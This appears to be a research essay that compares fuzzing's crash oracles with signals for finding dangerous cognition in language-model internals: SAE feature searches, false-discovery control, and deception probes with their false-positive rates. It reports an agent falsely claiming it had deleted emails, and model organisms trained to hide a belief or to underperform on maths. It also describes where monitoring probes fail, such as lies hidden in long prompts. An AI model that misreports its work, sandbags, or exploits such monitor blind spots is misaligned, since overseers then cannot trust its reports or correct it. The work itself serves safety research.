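# What could play the role of a crash when searching an AI model's internals for dangerous cognition

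## What a crash tells a fuzzer, and what a search of model internals returns

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. The practice dates from 1990, when researchers fed random characters to UNIX utilities to see which ones broke, and it is now routine. *SoK: You Find What You Seek* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fuzzing for computer hardware, reports that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, has helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. A fuzzer can find a bug without a description of it, because a crash shows that something has gone wrong, whatever the cause, and that is enough to start an investigation.

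People who study the internals of AI models would like to search them in a similar way. A language model computes millions of numbers as it processes a page of text, and some pattern in those numbers might show that the model is deceiving its user or working towards a harmful goal. Researchers can do an undirected search, looking through the numbers without first naming the concept or behaviour they seek. Such a search returns a great many items, but nothing crashes when one of them is dangerous, so researchers need another way to identify the dangerous ones. They could try small classifiers trained to recognise deception (probes), alarms for unusual internal activity, machine-written descriptions of what the numbers mean, and experiments that alter the numbers to see what the model then does. How well any of these could replace a crash depends on what a crash does for a fuzzer.

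### The fuzzing loop

Most fuzzers run some version of a loop that *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues) sets out as an algorithm. To test a PDF reader, for example, a fuzzer starts with a few ordinary PDF files, picks one, changes some of its bytes and runs the reader on the result. Extra instructions in the reader record which branches of its code the run took. If the altered file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file as a starting point for further changes. The loop may repeat millions of times before the budget runs out.

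On each turn, the fuzzer checks whether the input reached new code and whether the run exposed a bug. The first check, which testers call coverage, only affects where the fuzzer looks next. Manès and colleagues assign the second to a "bug oracle", a program that decides whether a run violated some rule of correctness. In basic fuzzing, the rule is that the program must not be terminated by a fatal signal, such as the one an operating system sends when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. This oracle adds almost no work because the operating system already reports the crash.

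Fuzzing has advanced considerably since 1990, but its oracles have changed less. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 1,068 OSS-Fuzz drivers, the short programs that connect a fuzzer to the library it tests. They found that 63.9% could detect a bug only if it caused a crash, and only 18.9% checked whether the library had done its work correctly.

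### Four classes of oracle

Deciding whether a program behaved correctly on a given input is a general difficulty in software testing, known as the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a record of what the tester did to a system and how the system responded. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some records. An oracle is sound if it never accepts bad behaviour and complete if it never rejects good behaviour, and in general no oracle is both. The survey sorts oracles into four classes.

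A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program should do. For a stack, a data structure where the last item added is the first removed, the statement might be that pushing an item and then popping it gives back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. The oracle performs the push and pop, then compares the result with the original stack.

When a program has no written specification, testers can often derive an oracle from something else, such as an older version of the program, an independent program for the same task, or a relation that must hold between several runs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives an example of such a relation from databases. In the query language SQL, a condition is true, false, or null for each row of a table, so three queries that each select the rows for one of these cases must together return the whole table.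 If they do not, the database has a bug, which the tester can detect without knowing the correct result of any of the three queries.

A crash is an implicit oracle. Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge, such as that a buffer overflow is nearly always an error, so they apply to almost any program without a specification or expertise in its subject. Barr and colleagues caution that behaviour that is abnormal in one system can be normal in another, and that a tool meant to provoke crashes is working properly when something crashes. So even a crash depends on somebody's idea of failure, though that idea is so general that testers rarely have to think about it.

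The last resort is a human oracle, a person who judges whether the output is correct. People bring expectations and background knowledge that nobody has written down, but they are slow. Barr and colleagues describe attempts to spread the work across paid online crowds, which ran into trouble because the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Making silent errors crash

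Many serious errors do not crash a program on their own. If a program sets aside ten bytes of memory and then reads twenty, it will usually get whatever is in the next ten bytes and keep running. The Heartbleed bug was an out-of-bounds read of this kind. It was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from March 2012 until April 2014, and let attackers extract parts of a server's memory.

Fuzzers catch such errors with sanitizers, which are checks added to a program that stop it when it enters an illegal state. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe the best-known sanitizer in *AddressSanitizer*. It surrounds every block of memory with forbidden zones and keeps a map of how many bytes the program may touch in each group of eight. The compiler inserts a check of this map before each read and write. For the ten-byte block, the map marks all eight bytes of the first group as open,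 but only the first two of the second group, because the block ends there. The eleventh byte is the third in the second group, so trying to read it halts the program with an error report.

Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tried this on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. With AddressSanitizer, a general-purpose fuzzer produced a crash after about six hours, and the report showed an illegal read of some 32 kilobytes in the faulty function. Böck already knew about the bug, though he tried to use as little of that knowledge as he reasonably could. The security firm Codenomicon, one of Heartbleed's two original discoverers, found it without knowing about it beforehand. According to Openwall (2015), its fuzzer succeeded because the firm had added a separate check on whether the server's responses met certain expectations.

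AddressSanitizer is about as good as an oracle gets. Serebryany and colleagues report no false positives and an average slowdown of 73%. It misses some errors, such as a stray read that jumps far enough to land inside another legitimate block. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, call it a "perfect crash oracle". They used it to check bugs that an AI model had reported in the Firefox browser, and all 112 that they sent to Firefox were real.

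### Errors that never crash

A sanitizer can halt a program only in a state that someone can recognise as illegal, and a well-formed wrong answer is not such a state. In 2015 The Fuzzing Project, an effort to fuzz free software, found that an OpenSSL function for raising numbers to a power sometimes returned the wrong number, with no overflow or out-of-bounds memory access. The fuzzer caught the bug by running the same calculation in a second library and aborting whenever the two results differed. According to The Fuzzing Project, fuzzing works for any kind of bug that depends on an input and has a "testable failure state", which is obvious in arithmetic.

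This is much less true of other programs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) cites the developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, who report that their vulnerabilities are rarely memory errors. Most are logic errors, which may not produce any signal a fuzzer can detect. Comparing two programs can expose some of these errors, but according to *SmartOracle* (2026), most comparison oracles flag every difference they find, including many that the specification allows, and sorting through them by hand is the main obstacle to larger campaigns.

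A faulty chip design does not usually crash the simulator that runs it, so Abarajithan and colleagues conclude from 52 hardware fuzzers that engineers must write a check into the oracle for every class of failure they hope to find. "Anything not checked remains invisible," they write. Neural networks pose much the same problem, since they turn almost any input into an orderly output.

### Fuzzing a neural network

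Odena and Goodfellow (2018) introduced *TensorFuzz*, to their knowledge the first use of coverage-guided fuzzing on neural networks. They couldn't measure coverage by code branches, because a network runs nearly the same lines of code whatever its input. Instead, they recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, and counted an input as new if its activations were more than a set distance from all those already recorded.

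They still needed an oracle, and they used three. The first checked for "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a deliberately unsafe formula. No image in the dataset produced a NaN, but in each of ten runs the fuzzer found an image that did. Ten random searches of 100,000 samples each found none. The second oracle checked for disagreement between two versions of a model, one storing its numbers in 32 bits and the other in 16. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images, but the fuzzer made them disagree on 70% of the images it tried by changing those images slightly.

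For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, Odena and Goodfellow instead defined failure as repeating a word too many times or producing any of ten blacklisted words. In 24 hours the fuzzer got the model to produce six of the ten, while random search got it to produce one. This third experiment comes closest to a search for dangerous behaviour, and it is the one in which the experimenters had to define bad output in advance. In Barr and colleagues' terms, NaN is an implicit oracle, disagreement between versions is a derived oracle, and the blacklist is a crude specification. The fuzzer used the activations to choose where to search, but not to decide what counted as a failure.

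Fuzzers still use NaN as a sign of a bug. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) describes a fuzzer that found 74 suspected bugs in libraries such as PyTorch, on which many neural networks run. A NaN check found 63 of them, of which developers have so far confirmed 35. The other 11 caused crashes, and developers have confirmed 8 of those. These are faults in numerical code, however, and a NaN check would not catch a model that lies fluently, because the model's computations still produce finite numbers.

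### What a search of a model's internals returns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in this space seem to correspond to recognisable content. A feature is a direction that some method has picked out as one unit of meaning. For example, activations might extend far along a feature when the text concerns a legal contract and hardly at all otherwise.

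One method for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary: $a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $a$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. The SAE learns its features without labels, and they are named afterwards. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove one (ablation) and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

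An undirected search with these tools returns candidates of roughly three kinds:

- a feature from an SAE's dictionary, together with the passages on which it is most active;
- a direction that some other method picked out, perhaps because activations vary a lot along it or because steering with it changes what the model writes;
- a stretch of text on which the model's internal activity is unusual.

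Like the PDF file that reached a new branch, all of these are worth keeping but are not evidence of a fault. A feature that is active on passages about lying might track the model's own intention to lie, or it might respond to any novel with a lying character.

Suppose a detector flags some of the candidates as dangerous. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, its recall is the share of dangerous items that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. If the search returned 1,000 harmless candidates and 10 dangerous ones, and the detector flagged 50 of the harmless ones and 8 of the dangerous ones, its FPR would be 5%, its recall 80% and its precision only 14%. At the same FPR and recall, precision would be even lower if dangerous candidates were rarer. Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and researchers then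 often report the AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

The crash sets a high standard for any substitute, and four tests follow from it. The first is that the substitute should raise few false alarms, since a person has to investigate each one. The target is AddressSanitizer's 112 out of 112.

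The second is low circularity, meaning the oracle should depend as little as possible on a concept of danger that someone specified before the search. A crash hardly depends on such a concept, unlike a blacklist of words, which depends on one completely.

It should also be able to flag a threat that nobody anticipated. This third test overlaps with the circularity test, but a signal can pass one and fail the other. A check for NaN isn't circular, because it involves no concept of deception, but it will never find any deception. A detector built around known lies might conceivably catch a new kind of lie, even though it is circular.

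Finally, other people should be able to reproduce the result. A fuzzer reports each crash with the input that caused it, so anyone with the program can run it again. *Orion* (2025) notes that the crash also comes with a trace of where in the code it happened. After Böck published his Heartbleed experiment, Kostya Serebryany, one of AddressSanitizer's creators, repeated it with a different fuzzer and found the bug even faster.

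## How many false alarms a large search can bear

For the detector with a precision of 14%, about one in a hundred candidates was dangerous. In a real model the share could be far smaller. An SAE's dictionary may hold a million features, most of them for things like contract law or French spelling. The rarer dangerous features are, the fewer false alarms a detector can raise and still be useful.

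### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a search returns $N$ items, of which a share $p$, the base rate, is dangerous. A detector with recall $r$ and FPR $f$ flags $Npr$ dangerous items and $N(1-p)f$ harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

In a hypothetical search of 1,000,000 features, 50 of them dangerous, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 40 of the dangerous features and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 0.4%. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need more than 40 working weeks to check them all.

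For true and false flags to be equal in number, the detector could flag only 40 harmless features, an FPR of about 0.004%. It would be hard to show that a detector is this good. A tester who tries it on 1,000 harmless items and sees no false alarms can conclude only that the FPR is probably below 0.3%. To lower that bound to 0.004%, the tester would need to see no false alarms on about 75,000 items known to be harmless.

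### Adding a second detector

One remedy is to run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps 32 of the 40 dangerous features and about 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones, which raises precision from 0.4% to 6%. A third detector like the second, again with independent errors, would leave about 26 dangerous features and 25 harmless ones. A person could check that list in a day or two, but it would omit nearly half of the dangerous features.

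This all depends on the two detectors making independent errors. Over the whole dictionary, the second detector flags about 50,000 harmless features, and these could include all 10,000 that the first detector flagged. If it also misses only dangerous features that the first one missed, the second stage removes nothing and precision stays at 0.4%. Less extreme overlap also reduces the benefit of the second stage. If the second detector flags 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%, about 3,000 remain and precision is only 1%. Researchers who combine detectors therefore need to measure the second one's FPR on items the first has flagged. Two detectors that use the same activations, such as two anomaly scores, may well make the same mistakes.

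### What the AUROC leaves out

None of this shows up in the AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it in a form that makes this clear:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen dangerous item, and $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of harmless items that score higher. Even an AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of the harmless items score higher than a dangerous one, which is 10,000 features in the invented dictionary.

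Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can also differ greatly in how soon they turn up dangerous features. Suppose the first scores half of the dangerous features above every harmless one, and 2% of the harmless features outscore the remaining dangerous ones. The top 25 features on its list would all be dangerous. With the second detector, 1% of the harmless features outscore every dangerous one, so someone working down its list would have to check 10,000 harmless features before reaching a dangerous one.

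Many researchers therefore prefer average precision, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall and approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, gives an example with rare positives in which the AUROC is 0.95 and the average precision only 0.32. But *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) disputes that the AUROC is misleading, arguing that the two metrics measure different things.

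McDermott and colleagues go further and show that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the AUPRC. The choice should depend on how the detector will be used. The AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, which suits a team that can check only a few items. It also gives more weight to improvements on groups in which positives are more common. If some kinds of dangerous feature were much rarer than others, choosing a detector by its AUPRC could therefore favour one that is good at finding the common kinds, which is a drawback in a search for threats nobody anticipated. For a search of this size, the most useful figure is probably the recall at the highest FPR the team can handle.

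### Testing many features at once

Researchers often have no detector with a known FPR. They may instead take labelled text, measure how strongly each feature's activity correlates with the label, and keep the features whose correlation looks too strong to be luck. They usually judge this by the p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the feature had no real association with the label. Researchers commonly accept any feature with a p-value below 0.05. If they tested a million features and none were associated with the label, they would still accept about 50,000.

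In 2009 neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several directions passed the 0.05 significance threshold.

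The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a million features, each would need a p-value below 0.00000005. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery under 5%, but it may also throw out most of the real ones. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a less strict standard, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. If every search reports at least one discovery, a false discovery rate (FDR) of 10% corresponds to an average precision of 90%.

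Their procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the highest acceptable FDR. It then keeps the first $k$ features. Keeping 50 features out of a million at an FDR of 10% requires the fiftieth p-value to be at most 0.000005. Such corrections are routine in genetics but not yet in the study of AI models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, still lists methods for screening thousands of neurons as future work for statisticians.

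A correction for multiple tests would remove the spurious directions in the random BERT, but it only guards against chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports another experiment, which trained a sentiment probe on each layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomised copies. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the real model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the randomised copies. Words like "awful" probably leave a trace in the activations even when the weights are random. The probes had found something real about the text, but their success was no evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

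This comparison gives its own p-value, $(1+k)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of randomised copies and $k$ is the number that did at least as well as the real model. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which is enough to test one claim about one layer but far too coarse to pick 50 features out of a million.

### Knockoffs for SAE features

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs valid p-values, which are hard to get when features overlap. A feature for exclamation marks may correlate with positive reviews only because it tends to be active alongside a feature for praise. Ruling this out requires testing whether the feature carries information about the label that the other features don't. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) states that it isn't clear how to compute p-values for such a test in many models with more variables than observations.

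Their alternative, called Model-X knockoffs, does without p-values. It gives every real variable a fake partner, or knockoff, and checks whether the real one predicts the label better than the fake. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of a small language model called Pythia-70M. The label was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The procedure went as follows:

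1. Record the features' activity on 4,096 labelled sentences and keep the 512 features with the highest average activity.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, and swapping any feature with its knockoff should leave the overall statistics unchanged. The program generates them without looking at the labels, so they add no information about sentiment.
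3. Train a single classifier to predict the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. For each feature $j$, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of the real feature's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Keep every feature with $W_j$ at or above a threshold. To find the threshold, write $n_+(t)$ for the number of features that score $t$ or more, and $n_-(t)$ for the number that score $-t$ or less. The threshold is the smallest $t$ that satisfies the following condition, where $q$ is the target FDR:

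$$\frac{1 + n_-(t)}{n_+(t)} \le q$$

The last step works because a feature that adds nothing is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. Enkhbayar set $q$ to 10%, which gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 of the 512 features. This satisfies the formula only if at most 11 features had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower.

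Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and three quarters do not. The second claim does not follow, because the method limits the share of false discoveries among the selected features but not the number of informative features it misses. The paper also reports that the selected features' average $W_j$ is 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ among the rest. Some gap is inevitable, because the method uses a threshold to select features with high $W_j$.

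The 10% guarantee holds only if the knockoffs come from the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar approximated that distribution with a bell curve, which is a doubtful fit for SAE features because they are often exactly zero. One of the three highest-ranked features, for example, was active on only 5% of inputs. Candès and colleagues found some evidence that the method still works when the distribution is estimated, but *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) points out that the knockoffs are then only approximate controls and the real FDR may exceed the target.

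The first step is a more serious problem when searching for danger. A feature that is active only when a model sees a rare trigger would have low average activity, so it would probably be among the 32,256 that Enkhbayar dropped before the test. The method needs more labelled examples than features, so a dictionary of a million features would require over a million labelled texts.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the method shows only that most of the selected features are associated with a chosen label, such as sentiment. To find dangerous features this way, researchers would need texts already labelled as dangerous or harmless, which is the circularity that a crash avoids. An association also does not show that the model uses the feature. Testing that would take an experiment such as steering or ablation.

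### Sorting crashes

Fuzzers also produce far more output than anyone can read. Manès and colleagues divide triage, the work of sorting this output, into removing duplicates, ranking what is left by severity, and shrinking each crashing input to the part that triggers the crash.

To find duplicates, many tools compare stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program crashed. A tool might treat two crashes as the same bug if the last three function names match. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) tested this method against the known bugs in one program. The method sorted tens of thousands of crashing inputs into 595 groups, though only 9 bugs had caused nearly all the crashes. About 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed a real bug.

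Newer methods do better. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn stack traces and sanitizer reports into lists of numbers, then grouped crashes whose numbers were close. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 bugs in 14 test programs, comparing stack traces exactly gave 1,213 groups, while this method gave 75.

That is over 6,000 crashing inputs per bug, compared with 250 false flags per true one in the invented dictionary. The crashes are still much easier to deal with, because nearly all of them come from real bugs and a tester needs only one from each group. Grouping similar features would also shorten the list of flags, but most of the groups would still be harmless.

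Not all crashes are genuine either. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) notes that some occur only because the fuzzer called a library in a way the library's rules forbid. Others do not recur, and Herter and colleagues could not reproduce any crash for 4 of the 54 bugs they started with. Testers can filter out unreliable crashes by rerunning the inputs that caused them. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models find bugs, counts a crash only if it happens in all three runs with the same type of fault and the same functions in the trace.

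Testers also rerun the program to shrink an input. They delete part of the file, run the program on what remains, and keep the deletion if the program still crashes. A researcher can rerun a language model on a flagged passage and get essentially the same activations, but this confirms only that the feature was active. Even cutting the passage down to the few words that activate the feature would not show whether the feature is dangerous.

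## Probes for deception and harmful intent

One way to judge whether a flagged feature or passage is dangerous is to train a probe to score activations for a label such as "deceptive". AI companies already run probes on user traffic to catch misuse, so there is some evidence of how often the probes raise false alarms outside the lab.

### Building a probe

The usual recipe starts from pairs of texts that are alike except that one is honest and the other deceptive. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, give an example. In one text the user tells the model that its role is to provide accurate information, and in the other that its role is to provide false information. In both, the model replies that the world's largest mammal is the blue whale. Because the replies are identical, any difference between the activations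 on their tokens must come from the instruction. With a few hundred such pairs, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on every text and record the activation $a_t$ at one layer for each token $t$ of the reply.
2. Fit a logistic regression. This finds weights $w$ and a constant $c$ for which $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot a_t+c)})$ is close to 1 on the deceptive texts and close to 0 on the honest ones, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.
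3. To score a new transcript, compute $w\cdot a_t+c$ for each token of the model's reply and take the average.
4. Score a set of harmless transcripts in the same way, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

The weights $w$ are a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activations extend along it. Anyone with the model and the probe can reproduce the score.

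How well a probe works depends on the layer it reads. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that an automatic procedure chose unusually early layers for two published probes, and that in most tests the probes hardly worked at those layers. Averaging over a long transcript can also hide a short lie, because the lie barely moves the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with probes for requests to help with cyber-attacks. A linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 99% of such requests when they were buried in prompts padded with whole code repositories. Using the highest value of a running average instead cut the misses to under 2%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%.

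An FPR measured on one set of harmless transcripts applies only to transcripts of the same kind. If a team sets a 1% threshold using 1,000 harmless transcripts, its position depends on the ten with the highest scores. The invented search of a million features required an FPR of 0.004%, and at that rate a team would need 25,000 harmless transcripts to expect even one above the threshold.

### Scoring a search's candidates

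If a candidate is a stretch of text, researchers can score it like any other transcript. If it is an SAE feature, they can score the passages on which it is most active, or compare its direction $d$ with the probe's direction by computing the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w,d) = \frac{w\cdot d}{\|w\|\,\|d\|}$$

The cosine between a feature's direction and the probe's is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta whose activations have 8,192 numbers, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about plus or minus 0.01 with the probe. The highest among a million random directions would be about 0.05. A feature with a cosine of 0.3 would stand out, although real features are not random and some may be close to the probe for uninteresting reasons.

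A related method uses the SAE's approximation of an activation as a sum of features. Substituting it into the probe's score gives

$$w\cdot a + c \approx w\cdot b + c + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i),$$

so each active feature adds $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ to the score of a token. Researchers could take a transcript with a high score and list the features that contributed most, which might include one that nobody had connected with deception.

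A high probe value for a feature shows only that the feature resembles whatever distinguished the deceptive training texts from the honest ones. People chose those texts with deception in mind, so a probe is a highly circular oracle. Researchers have mostly evaluated deception probes on transcripts, and a false positive rate measured on transcripts does not apply to a list of features.

### The Goldowsky-Dill probe

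Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known deception probe in 2025, for Llama 3.3 70B. Casademunt and colleagues rebuilt it to check their own code. They used activations from layer 22 and pairs in which every statement was true, so the training data contained instructions to be dishonest but no falsehoods. They set the threshold with 1,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers. They then tested the probe on answers in which the model plays a character, sometimes honestly and sometimes deceptively. The AUROC was 0.963, and the recall was 86.7% at a false positive rate of 1%.

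That 1% applies to ordinary chat. The FPR could be much higher on honest role-play, which is a harder case. This happened with Casademunt and colleagues' probe for another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. With its threshold again set for a 1% FPR on Alpaca, the probe had a recall of 90.1% on the role-play data, but its AUROC there was only 0.817. Suppose a share $f$ of the honest role-play answers scored above the threshold. Since 90.1% of the deceptive answers scored above it, a random deceptive answer would outscore a random honest one at least $0.901(1-f)$ of the time. The AUROC is the probability of this, so $0.901(1-f)$ cannot be more than 0.817, and $f$ must be at least 9%.

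The best probe found for the larger Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.791 on role-play, but only 0.553 on answers about topics that Chinese developers train their models to censor. The second figure is close to chance, though that test used just ten questions. In the main test of lie detection on censored topics, showing Qwen3-32B its own answer and asking whether it was accurate worked better than the probe.

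Even the original result depends on how the threshold is set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code sets the threshold differently from their paper. The code pools the tokens of all the Alpaca answers and finds the score that 1% of tokens exceed. The paper describes averaging the token scores within each answer and finding the score that 1% of these averages exceed. Short answers contribute few tokens to the pool but have more variable averages, which may be why the paper's threshold is stricter. On the role-play data, Cooney and colleagues got a recall of 96% with the code's threshold and 73.2% with the paper's.

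It is unclear why this figure is lower than Casademunt and colleagues' 86.7%. By either figure, the probe misses a substantial share of the deceptive answers in a test where the model was role-playing.

### False reports by agents

Deception may run all the way through a short role-play answer, whereas an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may lie in just one sentence of a long record. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a corrupted file, a search limit or a message from someone in authority. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the emails it was supposed to.

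A language model judge compared each report with the record of the agent's actions. It labelled explicit false claims as falsification and had separate labels for concealment and evasive wording. Excluding the runs it could not decide, it found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in none of Claude Opus 5's.

Gemini's weights are not public, so Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained one probe per label on its activations. They scored each run by its highest-scoring token. On 37 Gemini runs with a falsification and 295 without, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, slightly better than the Goldowsky-Dill probe's 0.963. But it caught only 7 of the 37 (18.9% recall) at an FPR of 1%, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These percentages are rough because there were so few positive runs. A detector that combined the probes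 for all three kinds of deception did worse, with an AUROC of 0.943 and a recall of 35.9% at an FPR of 2%.

These false-positive rates are per turn, while recall is per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be several times the stated rate. The AUROC limits how high that share can be. At the 1% threshold, the probe misses 81% of falsifying runs, and any honest run that triggers it scores higher than all of those. If more than about 2.6% of honest runs triggered it, the AUROC would have to be below 0.979. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 4.9% at the 2% threshold, but no limit at the 5% threshold, where the probe catches every falsifying run.

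The probe also depends on how GLM processes a transcript that another model wrote. GLM has the earlier tool outputs in its context, so the probe may be detecting a contradiction between those outputs and the report, which an attentive reader could also find. Detecting such contradictions would be useful for checking agents' work, but it is not evidence that Gemini's own activations differ when it makes a false report.

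### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, the models lied when instructed or pressured to. People searching a model's internals would be looking for worse cases, such as a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. Researchers imitate such cases with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. They found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of model organisms, so they trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters each. One has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another deliberately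 does badly at maths questions in English. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, showed the belief.

They compared these with lies on demand. For this they collected about 5,000 trivia answers from each model, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They did this for 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and tested four detectors:

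- a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design;
- a probe trained on the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had just lied;
- a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions;
- a second language model that looks for lies in the transcript and the chain of thought.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector leaves unflagged. With recall $r$ and FPR $f$, this is $(r+1-f)/2$, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. On the prompted lies, the Goldowsky-Dill design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

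The three detectors that do not use the chain of thought did much worse on the trained liars. The table compares the trained liars with the same two Qwen models before that training, when they were prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
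| Probe on "did you lie?" answer | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that recall exceeds the FPR by only four percentage points. The AUROC was 0.75, so the scores still carried some information about lying, and much of the failure seems to come from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had again set on Alpaca. Nobody searching for an unknown threat would have the examples needed to set a better threshold.

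The fourth detector reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies for being visible in the chain of thought. They also point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so any test set can only contain lies that some method can already detect.

A further experiment helps to explain why the two probes failed. Instead of training the original Qwen 3.5 model to hide its belief about the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues put the same instructions in its prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill design still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 for the trivia lies, so its scores carried some information about these lies, but much less. This design was weak on such lies even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its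 failure.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might contribute to an audit that also uses other tools. I think they could help only in audits where false leads are acceptable.

### Different kinds of lie

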